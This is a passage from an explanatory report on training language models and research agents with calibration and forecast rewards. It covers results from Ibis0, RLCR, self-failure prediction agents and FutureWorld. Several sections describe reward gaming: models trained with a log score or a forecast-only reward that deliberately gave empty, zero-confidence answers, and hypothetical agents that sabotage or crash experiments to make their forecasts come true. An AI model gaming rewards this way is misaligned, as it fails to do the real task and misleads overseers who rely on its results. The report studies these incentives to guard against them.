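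Ibis0 therefore outperforms these models mostly because it is better calibrated. Opus's resolution, the part of the Brier loss that measures discrimination, was 0.05. Perfectly recalibrating its probabilities within each field would reduce its loss to about 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20, between the losses of the two versions trained on the Brier reward.

Ibis0 discriminated better after training than before. For the version that answers immediately, about a quarter of the improvement came from discrimination and the rest from calibration. The version that reasons first did slightly worse after training, but it also trained on fewer hypotheses and fewer forecasts of each, so the comparison doesn't show that reasoning is useless.

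### What carried over to a new field

To test whether the skill was general, Igoe and colleagues trained the classifier on two fields at a time and tested it on the third. These classifiers kept 58 to 86% of the full classifier's improvement over untrained Qwen3 in reliability, the calibration part of the loss. They kept little or none of the improvement in resolution: 10% for drugs, 0.4% for gene dependency and −7% for genetic variants.

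Its Brier losses in the unfamiliar fields were 0.254, 0.234 and 0.299, so in two of the three it would have done better by always forecasting 0.5. Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that even the calibration may have carried over only because half of the hypotheses in every field were true.

This weakens the hope that forecast rewards teach a general sense of which experiments work. The classifier seems to have learned facts about each field instead. On genetic variants, the version trained on all three fields gave the right answer an average probability of 0.73 before it saw any evidence. Igoe and colleagues attribute this to the fact that people tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, so knowing about one reveals something about the others. Wang and colleagues did find that records from some language-model training settings improved forecasts in others, but those settings were much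 more alike than the three fields of biology.

The Brier reward did improve how the model weighed new evidence. If a result leads a calibrated forecaster to double its stated odds, the true odds should also double on average. Igoe and colleagues summarise this with a slope that is 1 for updates of the right size and lower for overreaction. Training raised the slope from 0.13 to 0.89 for the version that answers immediately. The classifier, despite having the lowest Brier loss, had a slope of only 0.41. (The calculation leaves out results that didn't move the forecast at all, which for the immediate-answer version were 68% of them.)

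### Using the forecasts to choose experiments

Igoe and colleagues then used the classifier to decide which of 16 hidden results to reveal next. For each candidate experiment, a second model trained on real outcomes wrote one plausible result that supported the hypothesis being tested and one that didn't. The classifier calculated how its forecast would change in each case, and the system chose the experiment expected to reduce uncertainty the most.

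Uncertainty about a yes-or-no question is 1 bit at a probability of 0.5 and 0 bits at certainty. The first experiment chosen this way removed 0.155 bits on average, compared with 0.023 for a random choice and at most 0.062 when a language model simply picked one. Removing 0.155 bits is like moving a forecast from 0.5 to about 0.73, compared with about 0.65 for 0.062 bits.

The claimed 2.5-fold advantage is probably overstated, because the same classifier both chose the experiments and measured the reduction in uncertainty. The system did only slightly better than Claude Opus 5 at raising the probability given to the right answer. It still needed 30 to 40% fewer experiments than random choice to reach a given level of belief.

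The immediate-answer version of Ibis0 did no better than the other models when asked directly to pick an experiment, so learning to forecast evidently didn't make it good at choosing. The improvement required a separate calculation for each candidate experiment.

### Rewarding correct answers as well

Damani and colleagues trained a model to forecast whether its own answer is right, an outcome it does control. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), gives the model 1 point for a correct answer and subtracts the Brier loss of its stated confidence. They compared it with training on correctness alone, using 20,000 questions. Some questions came without the paragraphs needed to answer them, so the model had good reason to be unsure.

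Accuracy was nearly the same under both rewards, but the Brier loss was 0.21 with RLCR and 0.37 with the ordinary reward. Under the ordinary reward, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. With RLCR, a right answer had a 69% chance of receiving higher confidence than a wrong one. The figure was 68% on six sets of questions that the model hadn't trained on, so discrimination carried over, unlike in the biology experiments. A model may be able to judge its own answers by similar signs in every subject, such as a gap in its reasoning, whereas ranking biological hypotheses requires knowledge of the field.

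RLCR uses a scoring rule with a limited penalty because, under the log score, a bonus for correct answers may not stop a model from failing on purpose. For example, a guess with a 0.34 chance of being right earns an average of 0.12 with the Brier loss but −0.30 with the log score. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0 under either rule.

Damani and colleagues compared the log score with the Brier loss by training models on a game where they guess which of five options will come up next. The model trained with the log score almost always gave an invalid answer with zero confidence, while the one trained with the Brier loss gave valid guesses and was right 34% of the time. The log score didn't cause this problem on ordinary questions, although its accuracy there was a little lower, at 59.5% compared with 62.1% for the Brier loss.

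In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) note that RLCR gives a reward of 0 to any answer stated with zero confidence, whether it is right or wrong. They worry that this tie makes learning unstable, and propose a reward that is at least 1 for every right answer and at most 0 for every wrong one. If its two calibration terms have equal weight, this is the Brier reward with a larger bonus for being right, but if the weights differ, a model no longer generally maximizes its expected reward by reporting its true confidence.

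A research lab cannot safely adapt a bonus for correct answers, because the equivalent would be a bonus for getting a preferred result.

### Agents that predict their own failure

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) comes closest to training an agent on forecasts about its own work. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, carried out simulated household tasks through text commands, and with each command it stated the probability that the whole attempt would succeed. In each of 120 rounds it made a group of six attempts at each of four tasks, and training rewarded both success and accurate forecasts. Hathidara tried four versions of the forecast reward, all based on the Brier loss. Two added a small bonus for forecasts near 0.5, and the other two added one for forecasts far from the group's average.

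The average gap between stated confidence and actual success fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the Brier loss fell by about four fifths. Most of this improvement came from learning that attempts usually fail, as the last column of the table shows.

| Measure | Before training | After training | Always forecasting the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier loss, all steps | 0.250 | 0.044 to 0.054 | 0.054 |
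| Brier loss, first three steps | 0.229 | 0.137 to 0.157 | 0.161 |
| Chance of ranking a step from a successful attempt higher, first three steps | 69% | 74 to 79% | 50% |
| Success rate among the most confident tenth of early steps | 49% | 56 to 66% | 20% |

Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, since failed attempts run longer. An agent that forecast a 5.7% chance of success at every step would have had a Brier loss of 0.054, about as low as the trained agents' loss.

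The last two rows are better evidence of discrimination because a constant forecast can't do well on them. They also cover only the early steps, before an agent can predict failure just from how long it has been working. Over whole attempts, a rule based only on the step number ranked steps at least as well as the trained agents did. An agent trained for success and correct formatting, without the forecast reward, barely improved on either measure, so the gain seems to come from the forecast reward.

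Hathidara also compared successful and failed attempts at the same task. In the household environment, the agent had learned which tasks it would fail at, but training didn't measurably improve its ability to tell which attempts at a task would fail. In a second environment, a set of text games, training did make early forecasts better at separating successful from failed attempts at the same game. For a research agent, predicting which tasks will fail would be like knowing that a certain kind of experiment rarely works, while predicting which attempts will fail would be like knowing that a particular run has gone wrong.

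The agent completed 19 to 20% of the household tasks after training, compared with 20% before, so it did not start failing on purpose to make its forecasts easier. Hathidara's reward weighted success and forecast accuracy equally, which gives success just enough weight to remove the incentive to fail deliberately.

### Learning from events as they happen

Most forecast training uses questions whose answers already exist. In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead trained three small open models on 500 new questions a day about events due the next day, such as the temperature in a city. Each agent searched the web and committed to a probability. The following evening, the system looked up the outcome, scored the forecast by its Brier loss and updated the model. All three models generally became more accurate and better calibrated over eight days. Some of this improvement might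 come from getting better at looking up betting odds, which the agents could read.

The system discarded about 36% of the questions because it could not retrieve an answer when it checked. For public events, this mainly wastes data. But if a research lab discarded every unfinished experiment, an agent that ran its own code could avoid a bad score by crashing the runs that were about to contradict its forecast.

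### What a research agent would need

None of these projects trained a research agent on forecasts of its own experiments. Ibis0 forecast other people's results, and Hathidara's agent forecast its own success at chores and games.

Such training would need thousands of completed experiments. The immediate-answer version of Ibis0 learned from about 16,800 hypotheses, four in each of 4,200 updates. Kanke's small experiments cost $3 to $5 each, so running that many would cost $50,000 to $84,000. An AI developer could afford that, but experiments that each train a large model would cost far more.

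A lab could save money by starting with experiments that others have already run, provided the model hasn't seen the results, which can be hard to ensure. In EDB-Bio, 53% of the hidden test results on genetic variants also appeared in the training material as evidence for other hypotheses. Removing all such overlaps changed Ibis0's average Brier losses by at most 0.005, so they had little effect here, but a lab would have to check for them.

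The training must also tolerate noise, since a single success rewards the most overconfident forecast in the group. It takes about 336 experiments to distinguish an honest forecast of 0.7 from one of 0.6, and training has to detect that difference by pooling experiments that the model treats as similar. Repeating each experiment with new random seeds would reduce the noise, but it would use up runs that could test something new. Errors by the judge add to the problem. Damani and colleagues found that errors in marking mathematics answers could destabilise training, and kept only problems with numerical answers.

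### Which parts of the agent to train

In a typical research agent, one language model writes the plan, the code and the forecast. A developer can apply the forecast reward to all of that text or only to the part that produces the forecast.

Damani and colleagues tested both options on question answering. They first trained a model to answer correctly, then continued training it with the Brier reward alone. When the reward applied to everything the model wrote, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. Its accuracy fell from 63% to 0%, and its Brier loss fell to 0, a perfect score. Accuracy was 62% when the reward applied only to the model's analysis of its uncertainty and its stated confidence.

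The first outcome is like sabotaging an experiment and correctly predicting that it will fail, but in question answering. The model learned to do this through ordinary training, without anyone suggesting it. A research agent trained to write code using only the forecast reward would have the same incentive, and a bug in its code would be harder to notice than an empty answer.

With this restriction, the model's confidence was only slightly better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones (53%, compared with 69% under RLCR). Damani and colleagues suggest that the earlier training may have left the model at a poor starting point, or that learning to answer and learning to judge the answers help each other.

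A sensible rule is to use the forecast reward to train only steps that cannot change the experiment's result. Reading papers, searching past records and reasoning about the plan can improve a forecast without affecting the experiment, so the reward can safely train them. Han and colleagues trained their agents' search queries this way. The reward should not train the choice of question, the threshold, the plan, the code or the report of the outcome. The executor must also not read the forecaster's reasoning, because reasoning trained by the reward could then influence the run.

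Restricting the reward to the forecast is also much cheaper. Ibis0 made eight forecasts of each hypothesis, and one completed experiment can score all eight. If the reward also trained how the agent runs experiments, each attempt would need its own run. At eight attempts per experiment, the 16,800 runs would become 134,400 and cost roughly $400,000 to $670,000.

The parts that choose and run experiments would then need a different reward, such as one for sound execution or for questions that reviewers consider worth asking. If one model does everything, training it to forecast can also change how it writes code, even if the reward doesn't favour predictable failures. Training a separate model as the forecaster avoids this. The lab could still use the forecaster to compare candidate experiments, as Igoe and colleagues did with their classifier, as long as the forecasts used for that choice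 don't earn a reward.
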